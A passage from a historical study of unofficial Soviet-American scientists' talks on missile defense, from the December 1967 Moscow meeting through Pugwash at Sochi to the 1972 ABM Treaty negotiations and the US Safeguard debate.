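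The December talks are much better documented. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences kept a confidential 51-page record that follows the discussion speaker by speaker. It is the most direct evidence of what the two sides told each other about missile defense. However, every Soviet remark in it is a summary by an American note-taker, probably the group's secretary, Benjamin Brown, who may have missed or misunderstood some of what he heard.

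### The briefing in Washington

On 5 December the travelers met Herbert Scoville of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, Raymond Garthoff and Helmut Sonnenfeldt of the State Department, and several other officials. According to the National Security Archive's *Notes from Washington Meeting*, which one of the travelers wrote two weeks later, almost all the specialists on the Soviet Union thought the trip would be most useful if it helped bring Moscow to official talks. Washington had proposed a meeting and was still waiting for a date. Foy Kohler, a senior State Department official and former ambassador in Moscow, repeated the advice that afternoon or soon after. He preferred the group to have no formal link with the American embassy, and told them to find an interpreter elsewhere if they needed one. He also suggested that they stop using the word "freeze," which had acquired a bad reputation.

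The officials wanted to know whether the Tallinn line, a chain of defensive missile sites in the northwestern Soviet Union, could shoot down ballistic missiles or only aircraft. They also wanted to know why the Soviet Union was building ICBMs so fast, why it wanted mobile ones, and why it was developing a weapon that would send a warhead into low orbit and bring it down before it had completed a full circuit of the earth. McNamara had discussed this new weapon with reporters a month earlier, at the news conference transcribed in the LBJ Library's *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara* (1967). If the Soviets raised MIRV, the Americans could properly answer that it was a penetration aid, which the United States needed because it was unsure about the Moscow and Tallinn systems.

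In Moscow the Americans put nearly all these questions to their hosts and gave that explanation of MIRV. They believed most of what they said, and some of them had opposed their government over Sentinel. Still, they were not speaking only for themselves. Doty told the Soviets that the group's views on the strategic balance were close to the administration's and that it had good contacts in government, although its members would speak as individuals.

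### The people in the room

The group met at the House of Scientists. Doty led the Americans, who included Wiesner, Long, Jack Ruina, George Rathjens and Henry Kissinger. Rathjens directed the evaluation of weapons systems at the Institute for Defense Analyses, and Kissinger was by then also a White House consultant.

Millionshchikov led ten Soviet participants, including Lev Artsimovich, Vasilii Emelyanov and Pyotr Kapitsa, one of the country's most famous physicists. The group also included the geochemist Aleksandr Vinogradov, the aerospace engineer Anatoly Blagonravov, the historian Vladimir Khvostov, who had advised the Foreign Ministry, and Georgi Arbatov, who directed the Academy's new institute for the study of the United States.

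The Americans seem to have known little about Aleksandr Shchukin. They misspelled his name throughout their record, and the correction slip places him at an electrotechnical institute in Leningrad. The National Security Archive's later list of participants identifies him as a lieutenant general in the engineering services and deputy chief of the Military-Industrial Commission, which supervised Soviet weapons production. If the Americans did not know this, they did not realize that the man who argued most firmly for missile defense was a senior official of the program they wanted to limit.

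Nine more people came and went at the back of the room without joining the discussion. The Archive identifies one as Colonel General Anatoly Gryzlov, who handled disarmament for the General Staff, and others as a second deputy head of the Military-Industrial Commission, a Foreign Ministry official and a KGB colonel on the Academy's staff. It also names Sergei Sokolov, a first deputy defense minister, though that identification is less certain because the Americans wrote down only a common surname.

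The American arguments could reach the General Staff and the weapons industry through this audience, without Millionshchikov's help. The audience also gave the Soviet scientists a reason to be careful.

### Action and reaction

On 7 December Doty (1967) had sent Millionshchikov a proposed agenda by way of Bernard Feld. In it he warned of vast and unnecessary spending on a new round of the arms race, which he said was almost too late to prevent. Among many other questions, he asked whether the two countries could find mutually acceptable limits on missile defenses.

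Millionshchikov opened the first session by accepting this agenda, but then read out one that the note-taker described as substantially different. The Soviet agenda began with an analysis of the strategic situation, ways of freezing nuclear weapons and cutting them to a "minimum umbrella," and ways of "reducing anti-ballistic missile systems and keeping them thin." Vietnam, the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and Soviet-American relations followed. The proposal to discuss reducing ABM systems was a change from June 1964, when Soviet members of the group had described their government as firmly committed to them.

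Doty spoke first for the Americans. He said that deterrence was an unpleasant code to live by but had worked, and would keep working if each side had a secure second-strike capability and neither could strike first successfully. In the early 1960s the balance had looked stable because the offense could beat any conceivable defense. He feared that this confidence would not last another decade. Soviet missile forces were growing quickly, China had advanced faster than anyone expected, ABM technology was improving, and the cost advantage of the offense was changing. He worried most about how ABM systems and MIRV would interact. Each side judged the other's programs cautiously and often overreacted, which left both with more weapons and less security.

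He no longer asked for a ban on missile defense. He said that both countries had evidently decided to have thin ABM systems, and that these would not endanger the balance as long as they stayed thin. The danger he saw was that each country would be unsure whether the other would expand its system.

Ruina then described Sentinel. It would have a few radars and a few interceptors, would intercept warheads far above the atmosphere, and could handle only a small number of objects at a time. He told the Soviets that it was designed primarily against China but that their own policy had strongly influenced the decision, because American opponents of ABM systems found it hard to argue that the United States should not build one while the Soviet Union did. This was franker than the official explanation, and it probably did little to reassure his hosts. The officials in Washington had mentioned that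 individual Soviets were already saying in private that Sentinel might be aimed at them.

Kapitsa questioned the American list of destabilizing weapons. He said Americans had for years praised their Polaris submarines because no enemy could destroy them in a first strike, and he asked why they objected to mobile ICBMs, which were equally hard to destroy. Rathjens answered that submarines were large and that an observer could count them during construction. Wiesner compared mobile ICBMs to the output of a sausage factory, which nobody outside could count. Kapitsa had a good case by the Americans' own standard of second-strike capability, but they objected on grounds of verification, because a government that cannot count the other side's missiles will assume there are many.

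### Whether defense drives offense

Shchukin asked whether the Americans were claiming that ABM systems had triggered MIRV, and said that if so, he disagreed. Rathjens replied that this was happening. He said the new Poseidon submarine missile and the multiple-warhead ICBMs were the American response to Soviet missile defense, though perhaps an overreaction. He then asked whether the Soviet mobile ICBM was a response to the American system, but the notes record no reply.

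Blagonravov took up the question two days later. He asked the group to imagine a thermal screen in the atmosphere that could paralyze every attacking missile, which everyone would welcome. Since no real defense was perfect, he said, they had to consider how an imperfect one would affect the offense. He argued that engineers would keep improving the range, accuracy, destructive power and reliability of missiles whatever the other side did about defense, but he conceded that defenses, among other factors, could affect the number of missiles. Shchukin agreed with him on both points.

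The concession grants most of what the American argument needed, since Doty and Ruina feared an arms race in numbers. The disagreement over MIRV was harder to settle because MIRV is a qualitative improvement that also increases the number of warheads. Herbert York's later testimony partly supports each side, since he attributed the decision to deploy MIRV, but not the early work on it, to Soviet missile defense.

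Shchukin did not accept the moral side of the American case. He argued at length that a country ought to improve its defenses at every level of armament and that doing so was perfectly moral. He could not understand why Americans had ever wanted to discuss missile defense by itself. Nothing in the notes suggests that three days of argument changed his mind. He did raise a practical concern, that an ABM system might also be used as an offensive weapon, and he wanted to know how small it would have to be to rule that out.

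### A day on Vietnam

The second session began at five in the afternoon on 29 December because the Academy's leaders were meeting during the day. The war in Vietnam took up the whole session. The Soviet participants took turns asking questions. Millionshchikov asked when the United States would end the war and said that he had not met a single scientist in any country who thought it justified. The Federation of American Scientists reported that Emelyanov had already turned down the American Atoms for Peace Award over the war.

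Kissinger gave most of the answers. He suggested that the United States could stop bombing North Vietnam if a trusted intermediary stated its understanding that negotiations would follow and that infiltration from the north would not speed up in the meantime. He said some variation in the rate would not upset the military balance. The Americans wanted the Soviet Union to be that intermediary. Millionshchikov replied that no intermediary could succeed until Washington showed a will to solve the problem. Kapitsa reopened the subject the next morning by comparing the Americans to Napoleon, who had taken Moscow and lost the war.

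The war also affected the talks on missiles. Millionshchikov said on the first day that he could not imagine an arms agreement while one side was doing things that might lead to a military confrontation. Near the end of the meeting, Shchukin asked what conditions were needed before the governments could start discussing limits, and he mentioned Vietnam. Doty pointed out that the governments had negotiated on the spread of nuclear weapons despite the war, and asked whether missiles were different. After a long pause, Millionshchikov changed the subject.

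The Soviet side was more forthcoming about the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The two governments could not agree on its third article, which concerned inspection. Emelyanov objected that Western European countries wanted to inspect themselves while the International Atomic Energy Agency inspected everyone else. At lunch, however, Khvostov told Kissinger that he thought the Soviets would be flexible. Three weeks later the two governments presented identical drafts of the treaty that included an agreed third article. Khvostov was right, but nothing shows that his remark helped produce the agreement.

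### Wiesner's four courses

Wiesner had written a short memorandum, which the hosts read in Russian translation. In it he recalled that Americans had earlier proposed to prohibit missile defenses, while Soviet representatives had preferred to limit offensive and defensive weapons together. He now agreed that the practical problem was to limit both. He asked whether the two countries could find smaller forces that would make each feel at least as secure as the forces it expected to have in five years.

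He offered four options. Both countries could keep building, with cost as the only limit. They could ban defenses and either freeze offensive weapons at an agreed date or cut them. Or they could limit offensive weapons and allow a limited deployment of defenses.

Khvostov thought an unrestrained race would be disastrous and wanted to concentrate on limiting both kinds of weapon. He did not take up either option that banned defenses. The ABM Treaty, which allowed each country a small system, was closer to his preference than to what the American scientists had asked for in 1964.

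Most of Wiesner's memorandum listed problems he had not solved. He asked how an agreement should compare a large missile with a small accurate one, or a mobile missile with one in a silo, and whether anyone could define a sufficient deterrent if the other side had a defense of similar size. He also asked whether governments might limit their budgets instead of their weapons, and how the other side would check. In discussion he favored counting launchers as the only feasible method, though he admitted that it counted a missile with one warhead the same as a missile with several.

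He still wanted to reach a minimum deterrent eventually, of perhaps 100 to 200 rockets on each side. With that many, each country would still have its deterrent even if it had considerably misjudged the other's numbers. He said missile defense would be extremely unsettling at that level. It would become useful only if both countries scrapped all their missiles, as insurance against a few that someone had built in secret.

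Doty was less attached to low numbers. He thought it impractical to aim for the smallest possible umbrella because China and France would not join an agreement soon. It hardly mattered to him whether each side kept 200 missiles or 2,000, since with either number each could destroy the other as a functioning society.

### How thin is thin?

On the third day Wiesner asked Millionshchikov whether he had really meant that he wanted to discuss how to keep ABM systems thin. Millionshchikov said yes, and added that Soviet information was "also too thin" for details. Doty then challenged the contradiction in the Soviet agenda. He said the first people to develop ABM systems should have considered whether such systems made any small deterrent unreliable and so blocked disarmament.

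Artsimovich answered that the Soviets made no distinction between thin and thick systems, and that perhaps the people who had introduced the distinction should have given it some thought. This did not address the question. He had welcomed Matthew Meselson's paper in 1963, but in Moscow, with the General Staff listening, he defended the Soviet position.

Shchukin made the best Soviet argument. He said the Americans seemed to call a system "thin" if it did not alter the balance between offense and defense, but such a system would be a cobweb and stop nothing. He added that a system directed at other countries would always look ambiguous to the Soviet Union or the United States.

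His word "cobweb" fairly described a small missile defense facing the forces of 1967. But the same system would be a strong defense against the few missiles that survived an attack on a minimum deterrent. The Soviet agenda included both a minimum deterrent, or "umbrella," and a thin defense, so it still contained the problem that had troubled the Americans in 1964.

The Americans had a partial solution. Wiesner could imagine an agreement that kept ABM systems small relative to large offensive forces. Doty thought the easiest proposal to picture would give both sides equal numbers of interceptors and radars, few enough not to upset the balance. Rathjens asked whether an agreement should treat the defense of missile silos separately, since short-range interceptors could not protect cities. Millionshchikov said he was not ready to discuss any of this in detail, and that the two sides should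 study the matter and meet again.

The Americans learned little about Soviet plans. Doty told the hosts that the United States had about 2,200 missiles and bombers and asked at what level the Soviet Union would stop if the Americans stayed at that number. Millionshchikov replied that reductions were mainly a matter of confidence between governments, then talked about the Soviet record as a peacemaker. Wiesner said later that it would be unrealistic to rest military security on trust alone, and that they should ask how a system could work without trust. Rathjens appealed for information about the Tallinn line, the missile buildup and the orbital weapon, which he thought looked designed to hit American air bases, but nobody gave him any. Kapitsa believed that the United States had rockets at bases in Spain and Lebanon until several Americans told him otherwise.

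### What Millionshchikov remembered of 1964

In response to Wiesner's memorandum, Millionshchikov said that Ruina had argued for a ban on missile defenses in 1964, and the Soviets had rejected the idea without seeing any need to analyze it. They had assumed that nobody could ban defenses without also restricting offensive weapons. He said their memories of the Second World War were also too fresh, and a ban was something "we could not put to our own public let alone to ourselves."

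This is the earliest known account by a Soviet participant of how his side received the American case, and it supports part of what the Americans remembered. It confirms that the Americans proposed a ban in 1964, much as von Hippel later reported. It also shows Millionshchikov still talking about the public, which fits Murray Gell-Mann's story of the breakfast at Udaipur almost four years earlier, where Millionshchikov joked that such a policy would not win a single vote.

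It fits badly with Gell-Mann's other story, in which Millionshchikov told him at Dubna in the summer of 1964 that the idea was "not so crazy." It also weakens Matthew Evangelista's reading that Millionshchikov came to accept the American position after the first exchanges. If the argument had changed Millionshchikov's mind in 1964, he would have known that at least one person on the Soviet side had thought it worth analyzing.

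The two accounts can be reconciled. Millionshchikov was speaking for a delegation, in front of generals and a KGB officer, and might well have kept an old private doubt to himself. He also had a reason to say that it was the Americans who had changed. But the official record, made at the time, describes a flat rejection, while the evidence for a change of heart is one American's memory, 33 years later, of a few words. The record is therefore better evidence of how the Soviet side as a whole responded to the proposal in 1964, though it cannot show what Millionshchikov privately thought.

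He also said it would be premature to put Wiesner's questions to the government. If he recommended them to one of its leaders, he said, he would be examined like a student, and he did not want to face questions he could not answer. At the end of the meeting he called the discussion purely academic.

Taken literally, his statement implies that any attempt to persuade Soviet leaders was still to come, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that he had already been pressing the American case on them. The statement may have been partly a formality, however, since Kosygin had reportedly approved the meeting and officials of the Military-Industrial Commission were present.

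Vinogradov was blunter about the limits of the channel, saying that not one Pugwash proposal had been implemented, neither the complete test ban nor the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. He said that the participants trusted one another but that the proposals had failed for technical reasons, and that the scientists would have to exert themselves at home. He did not mention the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, perhaps because it still allowed underground tests.

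### What had moved

Soviet speakers said repeatedly that the American position had changed. Khvostov was very pleased to hear the Americans discuss offense and defense together, and contrasted this with what he had heard from Americans at Udaipur. Shchukin called the approach "new interesting and hopeful." Wiesner explained that at Udaipur the Americans had only begun to assess the impact of ABM systems, though he and other advisers had doubted missile defense for years before that.

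Moscow had already suggested the idea in March 1966, and Washington had accepted it in January 1967. Some of the academicians may not have known this. For those who did, calling the American position new was convenient, because they could then present their own willingness to discuss limits on ABM systems as a response to an American concession.

The American scientists had given up two of their 1964 positions. They no longer wanted to deal with missile defense alone, and they no longer insisted on a ban. Soviet arguments may have contributed to the first change, but the American government had already conceded that point. The second change was due to Sentinel, since the scientists could hardly ask Moscow to give up all its interceptors when Washington had just decided to build some.

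The Soviet participants changed their position less, and the change was mostly in what they were willing to discuss. None of them said that an ABM system could make the country less safe. But they proposed discussing reductions in such systems, and Blagonravov and Shchukin accepted that defenses could affect the number of offensive weapons.

They also agreed to a list of questions for further study, which Doty and Millionshchikov revised together. The first, worded almost exactly as Doty had phrased it on 7 December, was whether the two sides could find mutually acceptable limits on ABM defenses. Another was whether both countries could agree to deploy only enough weapons for a second-strike capability, an idea central to the American argument. The list committed nobody to an answer, but it gave the Soviet side an agreed text, partly in American terms, to study after the visitors had gone.

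The Soviet scientists went no further than the terms Moscow had already offered Washington, so the meeting does not show that the scientists were ahead of their governments. The Americans also came home without what officials in Washington most wanted, a date for official talks. Doty urged that the talks begin while McNamara was still secretary of defense, but the Soviet government had not named a date by the time he left office at the end of February 1968.

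Millionshchikov promised further contact but could not say when. The Soviets had earlier suggested a larger meeting for June 1968. The next session recorded in the American Academy's history of the Study Group took place in Moscow on 30 October 1969.

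## From the Soviet offer of talks to the treaty, 1968–1972

On 1 July 1968, the day they signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union announced plans to negotiate limits on strategic arms. The United States had been asking for such talks since early 1967. Nazarkin, who later negotiated for the Soviet Union, writes that American arguments for limiting ABM systems eventually reached Soviet leaders, and that the two sides compromised by agreeing to discuss offensive weapons as well. He traces this to consultations that began with William Foster's lunch with Anatoly Dobrynin in January 1964, and gives the scientists no part in it. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 and a long policy review by the new Nixon administration delayed the opening of SALT until 17 November 1969.

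### Sochi and the later meetings

The nineteenth Pugwash conference met at Sochi, on the Black Sea, three weeks before SALT opened. The organizers gave missile defense its own plenary session. In May 1969, Feld told the American group that the session was meant mainly to update participants on the technology and its implications for arms control (Feld 1969, *Nineteenth Conference, Sochi, USSR, 1969 February-1971 January*). Franklin Long was to organize the session. George Kistiakowsky, George Rathjens and Jerome Wiesner offered a paper on possible agreements, which they described as an agenda for SALT.

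Most of the missile specialists the American committee invited, including Richard Garwin and Herbert York, opposed ABM systems. The committee also invited the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, a prominent supporter of ABM systems, but Feld suggested that he join the working group on European security.

The conference ran from 22 to 27 October 1969 and drew 101 scientists from 29 countries. At least five of the ten Soviet participants in the December 1967 talks attended: Mikhail Millionshchikov, who presided, Lev Artsimovich, Vasilii Emelyanov, Vladimir Khvostov and Georgi Arbatov. Paul Doty also attended. Time reported that Millionshchikov played Frisbee behind the hotel, hesitantly at first, with Marshall Shulman, a Columbia University specialist on the Soviet Union.

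The working group on nuclear weapons wrote that ABM systems and MIRV would "almost certainly" start a new spiral in the arms race unless both were stopped. It gave the American scientists' familiar argument that cautious military planners rate the other side's weapons at the top of the possible range and their own at the bottom, a practice it called worst-case analysis. ABM systems and MIRV would both widen that range.

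The group wanted both countries to suspend ABM deployment and MIRV testing for a limited time while they negotiated. The countries could do so by formal agreement, by simultaneous declarations, or by one side stopping and expecting the other to follow. Stopping the tests was urgent because, although each country could watch the other's flight tests from outside, every additional test would make a ban harder to monitor.

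The group also rejected the argument that a thin defense would help against a missile launched by accident. Its members doubted that anyone could get permission to fire the interceptors in time, and pointed out that the interceptors might also go off by accident.

None of the Soviet speakers in December 1967 had gone this far. Aleksandr Shchukin had denied that ABM systems were the cause of MIRV, and the Soviet agenda had included reducing such systems and keeping them thin, but not halting their deployment. However, the conference rules forbade attributing views to individuals or national groups, so the Sochi report does not show which Soviet participants actually agreed with it. They could also accept it with little sacrifice by their country. A pause would have held back American programs more than Soviet ones, because the United States was ahead in MIRV and had just approved a new ABM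 system, while the Soviet Union had already built much of the one around Moscow.

The two governments announced the date for SALT during the conference, so anything said at Sochi probably came too late to have much effect on the Soviet delegation's instructions. In his annual report, Feld called the conference one of the most productive in recent years, but the only discussion he hoped the participants would report to their governments was about the civil war in Nigeria.

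The Study Group met in Moscow on 30 October, three days after Sochi closed. Much less is known about what its members said there than about the meeting of December 1967. Some evidence suggests that what was said at its sessions in this period reached both governments. Garwin told Peace Magazine that before going to Moscow he used to talk with Henry Kissinger, by then Nixon's national security adviser, in his office. In Moscow the Soviet members sometimes left the Americans alone in the room, and the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov assured them that no word would be missed. Garwin took this to mean that someone was recording them. He was speaking more than fifty years later and gave no dates, so some of these visits may have come after the treaty.

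Other unofficial meetings continued alongside SALT. At the Pugwash conference in Fontana, Wisconsin, in September 1970, a working group discussed how governments had used the requirements of deterrence to justify building up their stockpiles. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disarmament and Arms Limitation* (1971) also reported concern that SALT might drag on without result.

In July 1971 several Americans went straight from an unofficial conference in Kiev to see Soviet Premier Kosygin. According to a U.S. Senate report, they included General James Gavin, the banker David Rockefeller and the former diplomat Charles Yost, and they discussed disarmament, among other subjects, with him. By then the two governments had agreed to negotiate an ABM treaty.

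### What the Soviet negotiators said

Vladimir Semenov, a deputy foreign minister, led the Soviet delegation at Helsinki. Gerard Smith, the new director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, led the Americans. Smith's opening message was that limiting strategic arms was in both countries' interest, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fifty Years Ago, the First Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Began*. Neither side committed to a proposal in the first round.

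William Burr's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (2001) reproduces a report Kissinger sent Nixon in January 1970 on what the Soviet delegates had said about missile defense. They were concerned about Safeguard, the new American ABM system. Semenov worried that such systems were destabilizing, and was thus using the American scientists' central idea in an official negotiation. Kosygin had said in London less than three years earlier that a defensive system did not cause the arms race, and Andrei Gromyko had accused the Americans of using "stability" as an excuse.

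Kissinger was not convinced that the Soviet view had changed so much. He told Nixon that the Soviets most likely wanted a limited system to protect them against attack by third countries. Nixon wrote in the margin, "This is what they will insist on."

Semenov's wording does not prove that the scientists had persuaded Moscow. He was speaking under instructions and wanted to stop an American program, so he had reason to use an argument that many Americans already accepted. A Soviet official could also sincerely call missile defense "destabilizing" because he thought Safeguard endangered the Soviet deterrent, without thinking that the interceptors around Moscow did any harm. Even if the idea came from Americans, it may not have come from scientists. Lyndon Johnson had put it in a letter to Kosygin, and Robert McNamara had explained it to Kosygin over lunch.

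An official who used the scientists' arguments had not necessarily been persuaded by them. In May 1969 Kissinger privately advised Nixon that banning ABM systems was "probably not in our interest." In June 1972 he told members of Congress that limits on ABM systems would reduce the incentive to deploy more offensive weapons, an argument Wiesner and York had made in 1964. Without the 1969 memorandum, a historian might take the 1972 briefing as evidence that the scientists had persuaded him. Few comparable Soviet papers are available.

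The terms the Soviet government was willing to accept are better evidence. In April 1970 the Americans proposed, as one option, that each country defend only its capital. The Soviet Union would keep its Moscow system but give up any defense of the rest of the country. Its delegation showed interest almost at once and firmly repeated its acceptance in August. That same month CIA analysts reported that the Soviet Union had already scaled back its plans for Moscow, probably because it recognized that a determined attack could saturate or exhaust the defense. The American scientists had said the same since 1964, although Soviet engineers could have reached that conclusion from their own tests.

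The Soviet government also changed its mind about negotiating on missile defense separately. At the Moscow meeting in 1967, Shchukin could not understand why Americans had ever wanted to discuss it by itself. When the talks stalled over offensive weapons in late 1970, the Soviets began to press for an agreement on ABM systems first, which was roughly what Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann had proposed at Udaipur. The Americans resisted. But a separate agreement would have stopped Safeguard while leaving the Soviet missile buildup unrestricted, so the Soviet change does not prove that the scientists had persuaded anyone either.

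### People in both channels

Shchukin, a member of the Soviet SALT delegation, is the clearest case of someone who heard the scientists' argument and then worked on the treaty. In December 1967 he argued for missile defense on moral grounds. On 30 November 1971, in Vienna, he proposed that the treaty explicitly rule out "the defense of the territory of the country." Article I of the ABM Treaty contains this commitment.

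Smith was impressed by the proposal and wrote to Kissinger on 8 December that it was evidence that Moscow accepted the theory of mutual deterrence. His delegation had suggested six days earlier that the offer might be more tactical, a broad promise meant to avoid the detailed limits the Americans wanted on radars and on future kinds of ABM system.

Shchukin had objected to a ban on future systems at the same meeting where he made the proposal, saying that no serious treaty had ever prohibited something unknown. On 10 December he asked why the two countries should prohibit new components that could do the same job better or more cheaply. These remarks suggest that he still valued missile defense as a technology, although by then he was arguing for strict limits on where anyone could deploy it. He may have changed his mind since 1967, or he may have had new instructions. He seems to have left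 no statement that settles the question.

Kissinger had attended the Study Group's first session in 1964 and the 1967 meeting in Moscow, so he knew the scientists' case as well as any official in the Nixon White House. But his memorandum of May 1969 shows that he rejected an essential part of it. The scientists thought both countries were safer if each could retaliate after a first strike. Kissinger objected to a ban on ABM systems because it would increase the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate against an American first strike. He suspected that the damage the Soviet Union could do in return would affect a president's resolve in a crisis. He preferred a plan with hundreds of ABM launchers, MIRVs and a large bomber force, which Burr thinks Moscow would never have accepted.

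Kissinger and Shchukin both attended the same three days of discussion in December 1967, and both later helped produce the treaty the scientists wanted. If Kissinger did so without accepting the scientists' reasoning, Shchukin could have done the same, which makes his case harder to interpret.

There is much less evidence about Mstislav Keldysh, the mathematician who was president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Millionshchikov was one of his vice presidents, and the program for the 1967 meeting in Doty's record lists Keldysh as host of a lunch for the visitors on the last day. He was therefore well placed to hear about the Americans' argument and pass it on to the country's leaders, but this doesn't show that he did.

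Arbatov also had ties to both the scientists' talks and the government. The index to the U.S. State Department's documentary history of SALT lists him in four documents but has no entry for Doty, Garwin or Keldysh. It lists ten documents in which Kissinger and Dobrynin discussed ABM systems. The index is a fair measure of how seldom the scientists appear in the American government's main papers on the talks. It is a poor guide to informal conversations like Garwin's with Kissinger, which may have left no official record.

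### The fight over Safeguard

The American scientists had a much more visible effect at home. Many people near the planned Sentinel sites did not want nuclear-armed interceptors close to their cities, and the Federation of American Scientists warned that the sites would attract enemy warheads. Nixon's secretary of defense, Melvin Laird, halted the program on 6 February 1969. On 14 March Nixon announced Safeguard, which used nearly the same equipment in different places. It would have up to twelve sites, and the first two would protect Minuteman ICBM fields in Montana and North Dakota.

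Congress had usually relied on the Pentagon and other government experts for advice on weapons. According to Spinardi, this changed on 6 March 1969, when outside scientists began to appear before committees of both houses. The critics of Safeguard included all four men who had been full-time presidential science advisers before Nixon took office. York, Ruina and Rathjens, who had all worked on missile defense at the Pentagon, also opposed the system, as did several members of Nixon's own science advisory committee. Wiesner, Kistiakowsky, Ruina, Rathjens and Long had all argued against missile defense to Soviet colleagues and were now making the same case to the Senate.

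The White House took them seriously as opponents. In March an adviser, Bryce Harlow, estimated that even the modified plan would lose in the Senate by 58 votes to 42. Another adviser, Patrick Buchanan, wanted to release secret information about Soviet and Chinese forces at the crucial moment in the debate, and expected Senator Edward Kennedy would have to ask Wiesner to deny it. Kissinger sent Harlow the names of more scientists who "probably favor the ABM," under a heading that described their views as unbiased. On 6 August the Senate split 50 to 50, and Vice President Spiro Agnew cast the deciding vote for Safeguard.

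Many people in the government shared the critics' technical doubts. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, told him three days before the announcement that the system "can't really do the job." The Pentagon estimated that four sites would let 200 to 300 Minuteman missiles survive an attack by 1,000 to 1,400 Soviet warheads, but that 2,000 warheads would overwhelm the sites. According to an Army analysis, the first two sites would save only 20 missiles in an all-out attack. In April 1970 Bell Laboratories, the main contractor, warned that Safeguard would meet its specifications but contribute very little to its military missions.

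One weakness was that each site depended on a single large radar. The radar was designed for Sentinel, which was supposed to face only a few Chinese missiles. A Soviet attack could destroy it first and leave the site's interceptors useless.

Nixon and Kissinger also continued with Safeguard because they believed that Soviet leaders were worried about it and would accept limits on their own offensive missiles to stop it. In January 1971, Helmut Sonnenfeldt and Wayne Smith of Kissinger's staff called the system a "bargaining chip," though they estimated that four sites would save only about ten Minuteman missiles by 1979. But the scientists predicted that the Soviet government would respond to an American defense by building more missiles.

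The Soviet government could do both, and the record of SALT gives each side of this argument some support. Semenov's complaints show that Safeguard worried Moscow, so it had some value as a bargaining chip. That value fell as Congress grew less willing to fund the system. Sonnenfeldt and Smith thought that Congress was very unlikely to fund a nationwide defense and might cancel Safeguard. Burr concludes that weak support in Congress, together with arguments from the State Department, the arms control agency and the Soviets, made the system Nixon wanted unattainable. He attributes the weak support partly to technical problems and fear of an arms race.

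The scientists had spent months explaining both to Congress. Their campaign was only one part of a broad opposition, but the evidence that it influenced the treaty is firmer than the evidence that their meetings with Soviet colleagues did. Its influence was mainly on the American position. In October 1970 the Federation of American Scientists said the opposition's greatest successes had come from deterring administration proposals.

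### How the two governments settled the numbers

The two governments took two years to agree on how many sites each could have. Apart from the offer of a complete ban, the main proposals were:

| Date | Proposed by | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1970 | United States | Capital | Capital |
| March 1971 | United States | Four ICBM fields | Capital |
| July 1971 | United States | Capital or three ICBM fields | Same choice |
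| August 1971 | United States | Capital or two ICBM fields | Same choice |
| September 1971 | Soviet Union | Capital and one ICBM field | Capital and one ICBM field |
| Early April 1972 | Soviet Union | Capital and one ICBM field | Capital and two ICBM fields |
| April 1972 | Settled in Moscow | Capital and one ICBM field | Capital and one ICBM field |

The first American offer, to limit missile defenses to the capitals, may have been a miscalculation. Burr thinks Nixon and Kissinger probably expected the Soviets to reject it, which would have made it easier to ask Congress for more Safeguard sites. When the Soviets showed interest, Laird worried that the news would leak and damage Safeguard's chances in Congress. In August 1971 Kissinger said, "I can't understand how it happened that we accepted NCA," using the official abbreviation for a defense of the capital.

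Nixon then tried to match the American negotiating position to his budget requests. The American proposal of March 1971 would have allowed the United States four missile-defense sites and the Soviet Union one. The Soviet delegation thought it absurd, and Petr Pleshakov, a Soviet deputy minister responsible for radio technology, questioned the Americans about it sharply but with good humor. Kissinger privately told Harold Brown, a physicist on the American delegation, that he had "no military rationale for the missile sites." He kept pressing for them because the administration had requested them from Congress and because he thought they put pressure on Moscow.

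Meanwhile Kissinger was negotiating secretly with Dobrynin. In his *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, Kissinger describes this "Channel" as the main venue for such talks from 1971, though he also cites Dean Acheson's warning that nobody loses an argument in his own record of it. In January 1971 the two men began working out a separate ABM agreement, coupled with a freeze on offensive missiles. When Semenov raised a similar idea with Smith in early May, Kissinger was afraid that the official delegation would get the credit. He telephoned Dobrynin in a fury and said that Nixon would take it as a personal affront.

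On 20 May Nixon announced that the two countries would negotiate an ABM agreement and a limit on offensive weapons at the same time. They had settled this procedure through the secret channel, but Kissinger had refused to agree in advance to limit defenses to the capitals, so the number of sites remained undecided.

The complete ban that American scientists had proposed in 1964 still had supporters. The United States had offered it as an alternative in August 1970, Smith strongly favored it, and Brown preferred it to any other outcome. Nixon ruled it out in the summer of 1971 by forbidding the delegation to raise it.

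The two delegations found the final compromise in April 1972, on a flight back to Helsinki from a skiing trip in Lapland. Raymond Garthoff, the American delegation's executive secretary, told Oleg Grinevsky and Nikolai Kishilov that he personally could see a solution in which each country defended its capital and one ICBM field. They discussed having about 100 interceptors at each site. The Soviets treated the conversation as an official American initiative. On 22 April Brezhnev read the terms to Kissinger, who was secretly visiting Moscow, and said they reflected the Americans' own proposal. Kissinger accepted the sites and the number of interceptors, and joked that Garthoff was an adviser to the Soviet delegation. Nixon and Brezhnev signed the treaty a month later.

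The low limits fit the scientists' argument that neither country should be able to defend itself against a full attack. But nobody seems to have calculated the limits from a theory of stability. The Soviet Union already had a system around Moscow, the United States was building sites in its missile fields, and each government wanted the same rights as the other. Soviet negotiators objected to a second American missile field mainly because American fields contained more ICBMs than Soviet ones.

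By this stage the scientists outside government had little to contribute to the treaty. The two delegations had their own technical experts and met almost daily, while Kissinger kept part of the bargaining secret even from his own negotiators. The 1972 agreements left two of the scientists' aims unmet. The participants in that year's Pugwash conference welcomed the SALT agreements and urged the two countries to eliminate the ABM systems that the treaty still allowed, according to a Pugwash planning paper for a later conference in Munich. The working group at Sochi had also wanted to stop MIRV testing, but the agreements placed no limit on MIRV, and both countries could go on adding warheads to their existing missiles.

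## How the case for the scientists' influence was built, 1972 to the present

Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov both died in 1973, about a year after Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty, so scholars who took up the subject two decades later could not interview them. The claim that they conveyed the American argument to Soviet leaders therefore comes mainly from Americans, some of whom had tried to persuade the two men. Much of this testimony dates from the 1980s and 1990s, during or after a second dispute over missile defense.

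### The letters of 1983

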